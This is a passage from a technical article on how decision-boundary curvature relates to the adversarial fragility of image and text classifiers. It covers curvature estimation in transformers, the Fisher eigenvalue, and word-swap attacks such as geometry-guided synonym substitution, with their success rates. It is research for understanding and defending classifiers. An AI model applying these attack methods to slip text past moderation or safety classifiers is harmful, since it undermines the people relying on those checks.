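The guarantee assumes that the curvature condition holds in every direction of the subspace. If the condition fails in a small share of directions, the guarantee weakens by that share. With κ = 0.25, m = 50 and δ = 0.1, a vector of length 3.4 is enough for 90 percent of inputs. A vector in a typical random direction in 12,000 dimensions would need a length of about 110 to reach a flat boundary, and would reach it for only half of the inputs. Besides boundary curvature, the theorem's condition also requires F to bend along the gradient.

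To test the idea, they averaged the projected Hessians at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. Random vectors from this subspace changed the labels of nearly 85 percent of new images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. An existing algorithm for universal perturbations did about equally well but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars to the boundary, the natural choice if the boundary were flat, did worse. The existing algorithm used no information about curvature, but the vectors it found also lay in directions of strong positive curvature.

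Together, these results are good evidence that positive curvature in the right directions makes an image classifier's boundary easier to cross, but they don't show that curvature identifies the fragile inputs. The directions are useful to an attacker because nearly all inputs share them, so they can't be used to tell the fragile inputs from the rest.

### Flat and still fragile

A linear classifier's boundary has no curvature, yet the classifier can be very easy to fool. Suppose its margin is a weighted sum of 12,000 coordinates, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and equals 5.14 for some text, like the margin of the "tedious" review. Moving every coordinate by 0.043 against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 5.16 and changes the label. If the coordinates are around 1 in size, each moves by about 4 percent. Movements of the same size with random signs typically change the margin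 by only about 0.05.

Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to universal attacks. With two labels, a long enough step perpendicular to the boundary flips the label of every input on one side, and the opposite step does the same for every input on the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that with L labels the required length grows only with the square root of L − 1, which is small compared with the square root of the number of dimensions.

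A flat boundary isn't guaranteed to be far from the inputs, even where flat is the best possible shape. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier of images that are generated from a simpler latent space, a space of hidden variables. Classifiers reach this limit if their boundaries are flat in the latent space. The same boundaries may be strongly curved in pixel space, so the result doesn't support flattening a boundary in arbitrary coordinates.

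Excessive linearity in networks is not a convincing general explanation for their fragility, though some researchers have proposed it. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

The best reply to the linear counterexample is that curvature is one contributor among several. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, accept that a model with low curvature and steep gradients isn't robust. But they argue that a small gradient isn't enough either, because under high curvature the gradient can grow quickly a short distance away. To separate the two, they divide the size of the loss Hessian by the length of the loss gradient and call the result normalized curvature. Their approximate bound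 on the change in loss after a step of length s is

$$s\,\|\nabla L\|\,(1 + s\,C)$$

where C is the normalized curvature. The curvature term contains s², so it should matter more for larger steps.

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with penalties on curvature, the gradient, or both. Each of the four models in the table classifies about 77 percent of unaltered images correctly.

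| Model | Loss gradient | Normalized curvature | Accuracy under attack, step 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, step 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |

Cutting normalized curvature by three quarters added only about 2 points of accuracy under attack. The second and third models have similar curvature, but the one with the much smaller gradient was more than 20 points better. Among the models with small gradients, lower curvature added 2.3 points for the smaller step and 4.6 for the larger, which fits the bound. Lower curvature thus appears to have helped, but far less than smaller gradients did.

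Even that contribution isn't clearly due to the shape of the boundary. For a linear classifier with two labels, the normalized curvature of the loss is p‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct label and w is the vector of weights. The boundary is flat, but this curvature still grows with the classifier's steepness and is zero only if the classifier ignores its input. This is probably part of why the gradient penalty alone reduced normalized curvature from 271 to 89, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest a similar reason.

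## How to estimate boundary curvature for a neural text model

Measuring the boundary's curvature separately from the steepness of the loss requires second derivatives of the margin function F at a point on the boundary, in directions along it. Standard machine-learning software can compute these for a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. The procedure doesn't need the full matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which is too large to be practical.

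### Choosing the space

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. The base version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so a text of 128 tokens is a point with 98,304 coordinates. The network later condenses the text into a single vector of 768 numbers, usually the one for a marker token at the start of the text. One can measure the boundary's curvature in either space.

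The single vector is much cheaper to work with, but the answer there is often zero for every text. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, and Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, write out the consequence. If h is the vector that enters this layer, and each label has a weight vector w and an offset b, the boundary between labels i and j is

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot h + b_i - b_j = 0$$

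which is flat. The boundary can be curved in the space of single vectors only if something nonlinear comes after them, such as the small attention module that *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) puts on top of BERT. Attackers change words in any case, so the token embeddings are the natural choice.

### The procedure

Let x be the token embeddings of a text with predicted label i.

1. Switch off dropout, the random disabling of units during training, so that F gives the same value every time.
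2. Choose a point y with another predicted label, such as the embeddings of the same text with several words replaced. Check the label at the midpoint between x and y, keep the half that has label i at only one end, and repeat about 20 times. The result is a boundary point b, and the label that ties with i there is the rival j.
3. Move b to the boundary point nearest to x.
4. Compute the gradient of F at b, its length, and the unit vector N along it.
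5. Write a routine for the shape operator S. It takes a direction v, removes the part along N, multiplies by the Hessian, removes the part along N again and divides by −‖∇F‖.
6. Use this routine to find the largest and smallest principal curvatures, by power or Lanczos iteration.
7. Estimate the mean curvature with random probes.
8. Record the curvatures together with the boundary distance, the length of the gradient and the number of tokens.

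Twenty halvings shrink a gap of 2 units to about two millionths of a unit. But b is then only where one particular line crosses the boundary. Step 3 replaces the boundary at b with its tangent plane and takes the point of the plane closest to x:

$$b_{\text{new}} = x - \frac{F(b) + \nabla F(b)\cdot(x-b)}{\|\nabla F(b)\|^2}\,\nabla F(b)$$

In the arch example, F = 2 − x₂ − 0.1x₁², a search from the origin toward (1, 1) finds the boundary at (1.71, 1.71), where the curvature is 0.17. The formula moves this point to (0.70, 2.05), then to (0.28, 2.01), and then on toward the nearest point (0, 2), where the curvature is 0.2. If the boundary bends away so sharply that κd is below −1, the moves overshoot, and smaller ones help. At the end, the line from x to b should be parallel to the gradient, and each principal curvature times the distance should be at most 1. Even if both conditions hold, b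 may be the nearest point only within its own neighborhood.

Skipping step 3 makes the choice of y more important. Paiton and colleagues found a higher mean curvature between an image and its adversarial version than between two ordinary test images. If a study used attacked versions as endpoints for some texts and unrelated texts for others, the choice of endpoints alone could produce a difference in curvature.

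### Second derivatives without the matrix

For 98,304 coordinates, the Hessian has about 9.7 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 39 gigabytes for one boundary point of one text. Paiton and colleagues could compute complete sets of principal curvatures because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, which makes the matrix about a thousand times smaller.

Step 5 needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, and *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gives the standard way to get it, there for a model's weights:

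$$Hv = \nabla\,(\nabla F \cdot v)$$

The software computes the gradient, takes its inner product with a fixed vector v, and differentiates the result. In the arch example the gradient is (−0.2x₁, −1). With v = (1, 0) the inner product is −0.2x₁, whose gradient is (−0.2, 0), the first column of the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take 98,304 Hessian-vector products, one per column.

Jetley and colleagues used the unprojected Hessian partly to save computation. With Hessian-vector products, each projection takes only one inner product and one subtraction, so saving computation is no longer a good reason to skip it.

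Power iteration starts from a random direction v, applies S, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along every principal direction by that direction's curvature, so the part along the direction with the largest curvature in absolute value eventually dominates, and vᵀSv gives that curvature's value and sign. Convergence can be slow. If the two largest curvatures are 1 and 0.9, it takes about 44 rounds to reduce the second direction's share of v, relative to the first's, to a hundredth of its starting value. If they are 1 and −1, the iteration does not converge. Running the iteration again on S − λI, where λ is the first curvature found, gives the opposite extreme. Every v must stay tangent to the surface, because S also gives a zero for the perpendicular direction, which is not a curvature of the surface but may be mistaken for the smallest one.

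Lanczos iteration uses the same products but keeps all the earlier directions, not just the latest, and combines them into a small matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of S. It finds the largest and smallest eigenvalues together and usually needs fewer rounds. However, rounding errors gradually make the stored directions less perpendicular, and duplicate "ghost" eigenvalues appear. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) analyzes this problem. Making each new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones prevents it and adds little computation over 40 rounds. *HessFormer* (2025) offers Lanczos software for language models, but it uses second derivatives with respect to the weights.

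For the mean curvature, Hutchinson's method draws a vector z whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The average of zᵀHz over many draws approaches tr H, the sum of the diagonal entries. Projecting each probe first gives the sum for the surface alone, so with m probes

$$\bar\kappa \approx -\frac{1}{(n-1)\,\|\nabla F\|}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(Pz_k)^{\top}H\,(Pz_k)$$

Suppose ten principal curvatures are 1 and the rest are 0. Their sum is 10, and the typical error with 100 probes is at most about 0.45. If 100 curvatures are 1 and 90 are −1, the sum is still 10, but the error can be about 2. Positive and negative curvatures are likely to cancel like this in practice, because Paiton and colleagues found both signs at every boundary point. Fawzi and colleagues found that the large majority of principal curvatures near images are close to zero, with a few much larger ones. The most positive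 and most negative curvatures therefore deserve more attention than the mean.

With 40 Lanczos rounds and 100 probes, one text needs 140 Hessian-vector products, about 700 times fewer than the full matrix.

### What can go wrong

It is best to test the code first on a surface with known curvatures. Paiton and colleagues used spheres, which can reveal errors of scale. But all curvatures of a sphere are equal, so spheres can't show whether the code finds the largest and smallest. An ellipsoid is a better test. For F = 1 − Σxᵢ²/aᵢ², the principal curvature at the tip (a₁, 0, …, 0) along each other axis i is a₁/aᵢ². Reversing the sign of the xᵢ² term for one of these axes makes the curvature along it negative, which also tests the sign convention.

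Activation functions without second derivatives, such as the ReLU, cause an error that is easy to miss. A transformer's attention and normalization layers bend as well, so the Hessian-vector product isn't zero and may look plausible, but it omits all the turning at the creases. The model's configuration file normally names the activation function. A second check is to compute the product from two gradients instead:

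$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla F(b+\varepsilon v) - \nabla F(b-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

For a smooth network, this estimate agrees with double differentiation across a wide range of small steps ε. With ReLUs, the two agree only until a step reaches a crease, where the gradient jumps.

The step can also be too small, because dividing by ε magnifies rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev put the best step at 0.001 to 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, with typical errors around 0.00001. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 0.01. These figures are for weights, and embeddings may have a different scale, so it's worth trying several step sizes.

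Some attention code cannot be differentiated twice. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, does not support it, according to *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026). Plain attention does, but its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. In the paper's test of a single attention layer, plain attention ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor at 8,192 tokens, while the paper's replacement handled 262,144. Plain attention is enough for a film review. The two-gradient formula also works because it needs no second differentiation. One way to check the code is to draw random vectors u and v and compare uᵀHv with vᵀHu, which must be equal. Code that loses part of the second derivative will usually fail this check.

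Numerical noise matters most where the gradient is small, because the curvature formula divides by the gradient's length. If that length is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the Hessian-vector product becomes an error of 10 in the curvature. Texts with short gradients can also have curvature that really is high, so discarding them all would bias the results. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic distinguishes real curvature from noise, because real curvature will barely change.

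Padding distorts the mean curvature. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes a method that stores every text as an array with a fixed number of rows and fills the unused rows with padding vectors. If the model ignores these rows, as it should, they add only zeros to the list of principal curvatures. The zeros still count in the mean, so padding a 40-token text to 128 tokens divides its mean curvature by 3.2. The gradient in the padding rows should be exactly zero, and removing the rows should leave the largest positive and negative curvatures unchanged.

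Texts of different lengths cause a similar problem even without padding, because a longer text has more directions to average over and more chances of including an extreme one. If the estimates rise or fall steadily with length, only texts of similar length should be compared. The endpoint y also needs as many tokens as x, so each replacement word should split into the same number of tokens as the original.

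The boundary point b matches no real text, but one can measure how far each of its token vectors lies from the nearest real token's vector. One can also repeat the search from several endpoints. If the curvature varies widely between endpoints, it reflects the search more than the text. Most of the principal directions may also lead to vectors that no text can produce. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimates that the internal vectors of six language models have an intrinsic dimension that is only 1 to 3 percent of their space's full dimension.

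### Comparing layers and rescaled embeddings

The same procedure works from any layer, with that layer's vectors in place of the embeddings. The results should differ between layers, as they did in the random-weight networks of *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, though a trained transformer may not show the same growth in curvature with depth.

Even the scale of the embeddings can be arbitrary. BERT adds a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector for each token, then immediately normalizes the sum to a standard size. Doubling all three sets of vectors would therefore halve every curvature without changing any predictions.

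| Change | Principal curvatures | Curvature × boundary distance | Number of positive and negative curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores × 10 | same | same | same |
| All embeddings × 2 | halved | same | same |
| Uneven stretching of the embeddings | change unevenly | changes | same |
| Another layer | change | changes | may change |

The last column holds when the same boundary point is compared before and after stretching. Stretching can't turn a direction in which the boundary wraps around the text into one in which it bends away, but it can change which boundary point is nearest to the text.

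The safest comparison is therefore between the curvatures of texts in the same model and layer. If two layers rank the same texts differently, there is no reason to prefer either ranking unless it better predicts which texts' labels flip.

### Measurements on text

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of true boundary curvature for a text classifier, including large language models used as classifiers. The closest studies measure other quantities.

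Liang and colleagues come closest in subject. They define a language model's boundary as the set of prompts for which its two most likely answers tie, and report that safety training makes this boundary "dramatically smoother and flatter". They base this on plots of the squared gap between the two answers' log-probabilities and don't compute curvature. The unsquared gap F would work in the curvature formula, but F² would not, because its gradient, 2F∇F, is zero everywhere on the boundary and the formula would divide by zero.

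Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, come closest in method. They study a vector added to the internal state of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compute second derivatives with the two-gradient formula and 40 Lanczos rounds. However, they differentiate a loss averaged over 12 prompts, and do not evaluate the derivatives on a decision boundary. They split the result into parts due to steepness and bending, and note that steepness typically dominates.

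Bouri and colleagues calculate upper limits on second derivatives, but only for older types of network. These limits hold for all inputs, so they can't be used to rank texts. Mabrok measures the curvature of the surface on which a model's internal vectors seem to lie, and *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures how sharply a word's vector changes direction from layer to layer, but neither measurement concerns a boundary between labels.

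Computing power doesn't explain the gap. Azizi and colleagues computed 40 products per layer in about 40 seconds on one graphics processor. Each product required two gradients for each of 12 prompts, for a total of 960 gradients. At that rate, the 280 gradients needed for one text's 140 products would take about 12 seconds. A thousand texts would take a few hours on a model of this size, and much less on BERT. To use such a model as a classifier, one would set F to the score of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative" and vary only the embeddings of the text, not those of the instructions.

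## What curvature can say about changing words

Curvature describes how a decision boundary bends over very small distances, but someone editing text can't make changes that small. Replacing "tedious" with "wordy" moves that word's vector the full distance between the two words in embedding space and leaves the other words' vectors unchanged.

### Jumps of fixed size

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) argues against explaining text classifiers by their gradients because texts are isolated points in embedding space. The classifier will never receive an input from a text's immediate surroundings, so its behavior there has no meaning in itself. The objection applies equally to second derivatives. The paper allows that behavior close to a text may indicate what happens farther away, but only if someone has checked that it does.

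A made-up example shows how the check could fail. Suppose that on the straight line from a word to its replacement the margin is

$$F(t) = 1 - 3t^2 + 2.5\,t^3$$

where t goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is zero, so the first-order forecast is that the swap leaves the margin at 1. The second derivative at the start is −6, which lowers the forecast to −2, and the label should flip. In fact the margin after the swap is 0.5, and it stays positive the whole way. The cubic term is negligible near the original word but decisive at the replacement.

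Researchers have adapted gradients to words in several ways. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes that people usually look at the length of each word's gradient and ignore its direction, since no word need lie that way. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces the tiny move with a swap to one of the nearest words in embedding space. *HotFlip* (2017), an attack that changes single characters, keeps the gradient but applies it to the whole jump. Xu and colleagues do the same for words. They mask a word, compute the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the mask's vector, and estimate the effect of putting word w there as

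$$\Delta \log p \approx \nabla \log p \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}})$$

where e stands for a word's vector. One gradient per position is enough to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary, which makes the method very fast. It also assumes that the slope at the mask holds all the way to w.

### How well derivatives predict a swap

The most detailed test of such forecasts comes from research on the inner workings of language models. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) replaced one word of a prompt with a random one, or swapped a name, and recorded how the output of a single component, such as an attention head, changed. They then made only that change inside the model and compared its true effect on the log-probability of the correct next word with the effect forecast from derivatives. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest effects,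 as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and change | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name swap | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, name swap | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random word in a factual sentence | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, name swap | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Adding the second derivative reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia with name swaps, where the jump was too long for a single quadratic and the forecast overshot, as in the cubic example. The last column shows the error after dividing the jump into five parts and computing new derivatives for each. This reduced the error a lot for name swaps but hardly at all for factual sentences, where it stayed above 30 percent in all five models. Enough small steps should recover any smooth change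 exactly, so either the score changes very abruptly along the way or the approximation isn't the only source of error.

First-order forecasts have done worse elsewhere. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they explained 27 percent of the variation in true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation between forecast and true effects of 0.95 for one robot-control model and 0.09 for another. The quality of a local approximation evidently varies so much between models that a result for one may not hold for another.

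All of these studies changed the output of components inside the network, not the word vectors that enter it. The effects of changing word vectors may be harder to forecast. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the second derivatives changed more than 30 times as fast along the jump in the first layer as in the middle layers, although Gemma 2, a newer model, showed no such pattern. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test for a text classifier, which would use the gradient and Hessian in embedding space to forecast the margins after many real word swaps and compare them with the actual margins. The closest evidence is about another score, the Fisher eigenvalue, which Datta and colleagues compared with swaps that flip the label. The next section covers that work.

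### An attack that aims at the boundary

An attack can use geometry without relying on derivatives over a long jump. The attack that Meng and Wattenhofer used on the "tedious" review follows the usual loop of picking the most important word and trying synonyms for it, but it chooses among the synonyms geometrically. It computes a single vector for the whole text and finds the nearest boundary point with DeepFool, an algorithm from image research. Then it runs the network on each synonym from the dictionary WordNet and keeps the one that moves the text vector farthest in the direction of that point.

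In a review of a dinosaur film, "boredom" became "ennui", "save" became "preserve" and "unfortunately" became "regrettably". The distance to the boundary fell from 0.80 to 0.56, then 0.25, then −0.14, which is on the other side of the boundary.

The tests used IMDB reviews and AG's News, a collection of news stories on four topics. On reviews, the attack succeeded against 96.1 percent of a convolutional network's correct predictions and 99.1 percent of a recurrent network's, and it replaced about 3 percent of the words. The success rates for an earlier attack, PWWS, were 89.0 and 84.1 percent. On news, the new attack's rates were 86.5 and 87.1 percent, compared with 86.0 and 79.9 percent for PWWS, but it replaced about 15 percent of the words. People still labeled 90 percent of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 92 percent of the originals. On news, their accuracy dropped from 90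 to 81 percent.

The boundary between two labels is flat in the space of text vectors, so these results are not evidence about curvature. For film reviews, the synonym that moves the text farthest toward the boundary therefore also lowers F the most, and an attacker who just compared the scores would pick the same one. With four topics, the geometry at least helps the attacker choose which rival label to aim for.

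Meng and Wattenhofer designed the attack for models with a fixed vector for each word and left BERT to future work. In later attacks, both Belde and colleagues and Singh and colleagues chose words using only the classifier's outputs, without looking for the boundary.

### Two swaps together

Second derivatives have a clear meaning for words when two words change at once. Suppose a text has a margin of 1.0, and swaps A and B each lower it by 0.3 when made alone. If the effects add up, making both swaps leaves a margin of 0.4 and the label stays the same. If the two swaps together instead lower the margin by 1.2, it falls to −0.2 and the label flips.

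The discrete second difference measures how far the two effects are from adding up. If swap A changes the embedding by u and swap B, at another position, changes it by v, it is

$$\Delta_{uv}F = F(x+u+v) - F(x+u) - F(x+v) + F(x)$$

In the example this is −0.2 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 1.0 = −0.6, the true margin minus the forecast of 0.4. A positive value would mean the swaps partly cancel each other.

Now let F be quadratic, so that the second-order approximation from the first section is exact for steps of any length. The constant and the gradient terms cancel in the second difference, which leaves

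$$\Delta_{uv}F = \tfrac12 (u+v)^{\top}H(u+v) - \tfrac12 u^{\top}Hu - \tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv = u^{\top}Hv$$

This is the mixed Hessian term, the part of the second derivative that links the two words. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes the correspondence using the corners of a rectangle. If the second difference is zero, a plane passes through the four scores. For a smooth F that isn't quadratic, the second difference equals the average of uᵀHv over the parallelogram between the four texts. So the Hessian at the original text may give a poor estimate of the interaction, but the second difference is exact however large the jumps are. It also requires only four runs of the classifier, all on real texts.

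A review that calls a film both "bad" and "awful" could show such an interaction. In a sentiment example from Tsang and colleagues, these two words together lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Removing both therefore raises the score by more than the sum of removing each alone, because either word keeps the review negative if it remains.

The usual attack loop would find the pair in the example above, because it makes the first swap before testing the second, but it can miss pairs in which neither swap lowers the margin alone. *HotFlip* addresses this with a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts as candidates. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) chooses several words by their gradients and then tries combinations of replacements. Testing every pair takes a lot of computation,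 since a 40-word review with ten replacements per word has 400 single swaps but 78,000 pairs. A Hessian-vector product Hu estimates how one swap interacts with all the others, so 400 products cover every pair, and the classifier needs to run only on the most promising ones. A later section covers training methods that limit these pairwise terms.

### Interaction is not the same as boundary curvature

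A boundary can be strongly curved even if no two swaps interact. For example, a classifier might use a nonlinear function to compute a score from each word's vector, then add up the scores. Its boundary in embedding space may be strongly curved, but every mixed term is zero, and replacing "dull" with "slow" at a given position changes the margin by the same amount in every text. A table of word scores would predict the effect of every swap exactly, without any information about curvature.

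Where swaps do interact, the sign of the curvature can be surprising. In the example with margins of 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.2, let s and t be the fractions of swaps A and B completed, and assume that F doesn't bend along either swap alone:

$$F = 1 - 0.3s - 0.3t - 0.6st$$

If both swaps proceed together, they reach the boundary at s = t = 0.88. Without the interaction, they would have to go to 1.67, well past the replacement words. With each swap taken as one unit long, the curvature at the crossing in this plane is −0.51, so the boundary bends away from the text and the rival label's region bulges toward it in the direction of the double swap. In the earlier comparison of parabolas, negative curvature made a text harder to flip, but the distance to the nearest boundary point was fixed. Here the interaction that causes the negative curvature also brings the boundary closer, so high positive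 curvature would be the wrong warning sign for this text.

### Neighboring sentences

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Double Perturbation*, 2021) study pairs of changes without using derivatives. They start from a sentence whose label survives a synonym swap, such as "film" to "movie", then look for a similar sentence whose label changes under the same swap. The similar sentence may differ in meaning from the original, because only the swap is supposed to preserve meaning. If no such sentence exists, they call the model "second-order robust", where "second-order" refers to the two rounds of editing, not to second derivatives.

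They tested sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. For BERT, 94.3 percent of sentences had a vulnerable neighbor within two word changes. Training against synonym swaps helped less than attacks on the original sentences suggested. A genetic attack on those sentences succeeded 23 percent of the time against a convolutional network trained this way, yet 96 percent of them had a vulnerable neighbor within six word changes, and the neighbors differed by 1.3 words on average. In a sample of 100 successful cases, human raters found that the synonym swap preserved the sentiment of 85 percent of the original sentences but 71 percent of the neighbors, so some of the label changes may have been correct.

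The finding makes it hard to call a single text robust, since a text one word away may not be. But it doesn't show that swaps interact. Suppose the margin is 1.0, the first edit lowers it by 0.8, and the synonym swap lowers it by 0.3. The swap takes the original from 1.0 to 0.7 and the neighbor from 0.2 to −0.1. Only the neighbor's label flips, because the first edit had already moved it closer to the boundary, and the second difference is zero. The success rates reported by Zhang and colleagues don't distinguish such cases from real interactions, but the margins of all four versions of each sentence would.

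### When the texts themselves lie on a curve

Curvature can also describe how texts are arranged in embedding space. In *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, Bedratyuk (2026) wrote three sentence templates, about government policy, teaching and medicine. Each template has four slots, with 18 similar words or phrases for each slot. Filling the slots in every way gives 104,976 sentences per template. A language model turned each sentence into 768 numbers, which Bedratyuk reduced to 36 or 37 while keeping 90 percent of the variation. He then fitted surfaces of the form f(z) = 0 to each cloud of points, with f linear, quadratic or cubic.

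| Template | Error of flat surface | Error of quadratic surface | Error of cubic surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.230 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Teaching | 0.158 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Medicine | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The curved surfaces also fitted held-out sentences better. With a second embedding model, the quadratic surface reduced the error by a factor of about 6 to 7.

The quadratic surface is much more flexible than the flat one, with 741 coefficients against 38 in 37 dimensions. It can also fit well even if the cloud does not bend. For example, if two swaps have equally large, perpendicular effects on the embedding that simply add up, the embeddings of the four possible sentences form a square. A circle passes through all four corners, but no straight line does. The sentences from a template form a larger grid of this kind, and the held-out sentences belong to the same grid, so some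 of the improvement may come from the template.

Even when a cloud bends, we can't infer the boundary's shape from it, because the surface is fitted without a classifier. Bedratyuk divides the size of the Hessian of f by the length of the gradient of f. This closely resembles the formula for boundary curvature, but the surface f = 0 runs through the sentences instead of between labels. In a separate experiment, he trained logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, to recognize which of 18 phrases filled one of the slots. Adding artificial points from the fitted surface didn't help. With ten real examples per phrase, accuracy was 35.7 percent without the artificial points and 35.3 percent with them.

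A curved cloud of points can still matter for fragility when the boundary is flat. Suppose a series of paraphrases lies along the parabola x₂ = x₁², and the classifier changes its label at the straight line x₂ = 1. As x₁ goes from −2 to 2, the label changes at x₁ = −1 and changes back at x₁ = 1.

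## The Fisher eigenvalue, the main fragility score tested on text

The Fisher eigenvalue describes how fast a classifier's output probabilities can change near a text. It gives no information about how the decision boundary bends, although some researchers call it a curvature. In the most direct test of a geometric score against word swaps, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022) computed the eigenvalue for reviews and news stories and checked whether the texts with high values were the ones whose labels changed. Their workshop paper, *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, is a later, shorter version of *Geometry matters*.

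### From output probabilities to a matrix

Suppose a classifier gives a text x the label probabilities pᵢ(x), and a small step δ in embedding space changes them to pᵢ(x+δ). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

$$D(\delta) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x+\delta)}$$

It is zero if nothing changes. A shift from 50/50 to 60/40, for example, gives 0.0204.

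For a small step, the logarithm in the denominator is approximately

$$\ln p_i(x+\delta) \approx \ln p_i + \nabla \ln p_i\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\,\nabla^2 \ln p_i\;\delta$$

The terms with a single δ cancel in the sum. Weighting ∇ln pᵢ by pᵢ gives ∇pᵢ, and these add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. That leaves the second derivatives, which split into two parts:

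$$\nabla^2 \ln p_i = \frac{\nabla^2 p_i}{p_i} - \nabla \ln p_i\,(\nabla \ln p_i)^{\top}$$

After weighting by pᵢ, the first part also adds up to zero, for the same reason. Only products of first derivatives remain:

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla \ln p_i\,(\nabla \ln p_i)^{\top}$$

The Fisher eigenvalue λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. A short step of length s changes the output by at most about ½λs², and the change is largest along the corresponding eigenvector. Datta and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which doesn't affect the ranking of texts.

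The approach comes from research on images. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) derived the same matrix and used its leading eigenvector to attack classifiers. For 800 random images, they found that the smallest step that changed the label shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the eigenvalue. They also describe vulnerability using "the principal curvature of KL divergence", which may be where the talk of curvature comes from. The phrase is accurate, but it describes how steeply D rises from zero as δ grows, not the shape of a boundary.

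For text, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the classifier to get the probability of each label.
2. Compute the gradient of each log-probability with respect to the text's embedding.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, weight the result by the label's probability, and add up the results to get G.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of G and return the largest.

Step 3 is wasteful because G is large but has few nonzero eigenvalues. G has 144 million entries for the 40-word review with 12,000 coordinates, but *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) notes that with M labels it has at most M − 1 nonzero eigenvalues.

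A much smaller table, with one row and one column per label, gives the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. For a news classifier with four labels, this table has 16 entries. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut for images.

### The formula for two labels

With two labels, let p be the probability of the predicted label and F its margin over the other, so that F is also the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The gradients of the two log-probabilities are (1 − p)∇F and −p∇F. Putting them into the formula for G gives

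$$G = \left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right]\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top} = p(1-p)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top}$$

This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue:

$$\lambda = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla F\|^2$$

The first factor measures uncertainty and the second measures steepness. If the gradient has length 2, λ is 1.0 at p = 0.5 but about 0.04 at p = 0.99. The leading eigenvector points along the gradient of F, so with two labels the attack by Zhao and colleagues moves along the same line as an ordinary gradient attack.

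λ measures the part of the loss Hessian due to steepness and leaves out the part due to bending. Datta and colleagues call its logarithm "a second order statistic", and the derivation goes to second order in δ, but the result contains no second derivative of F. A linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, still gives some texts a much higher eigenvalue than others.

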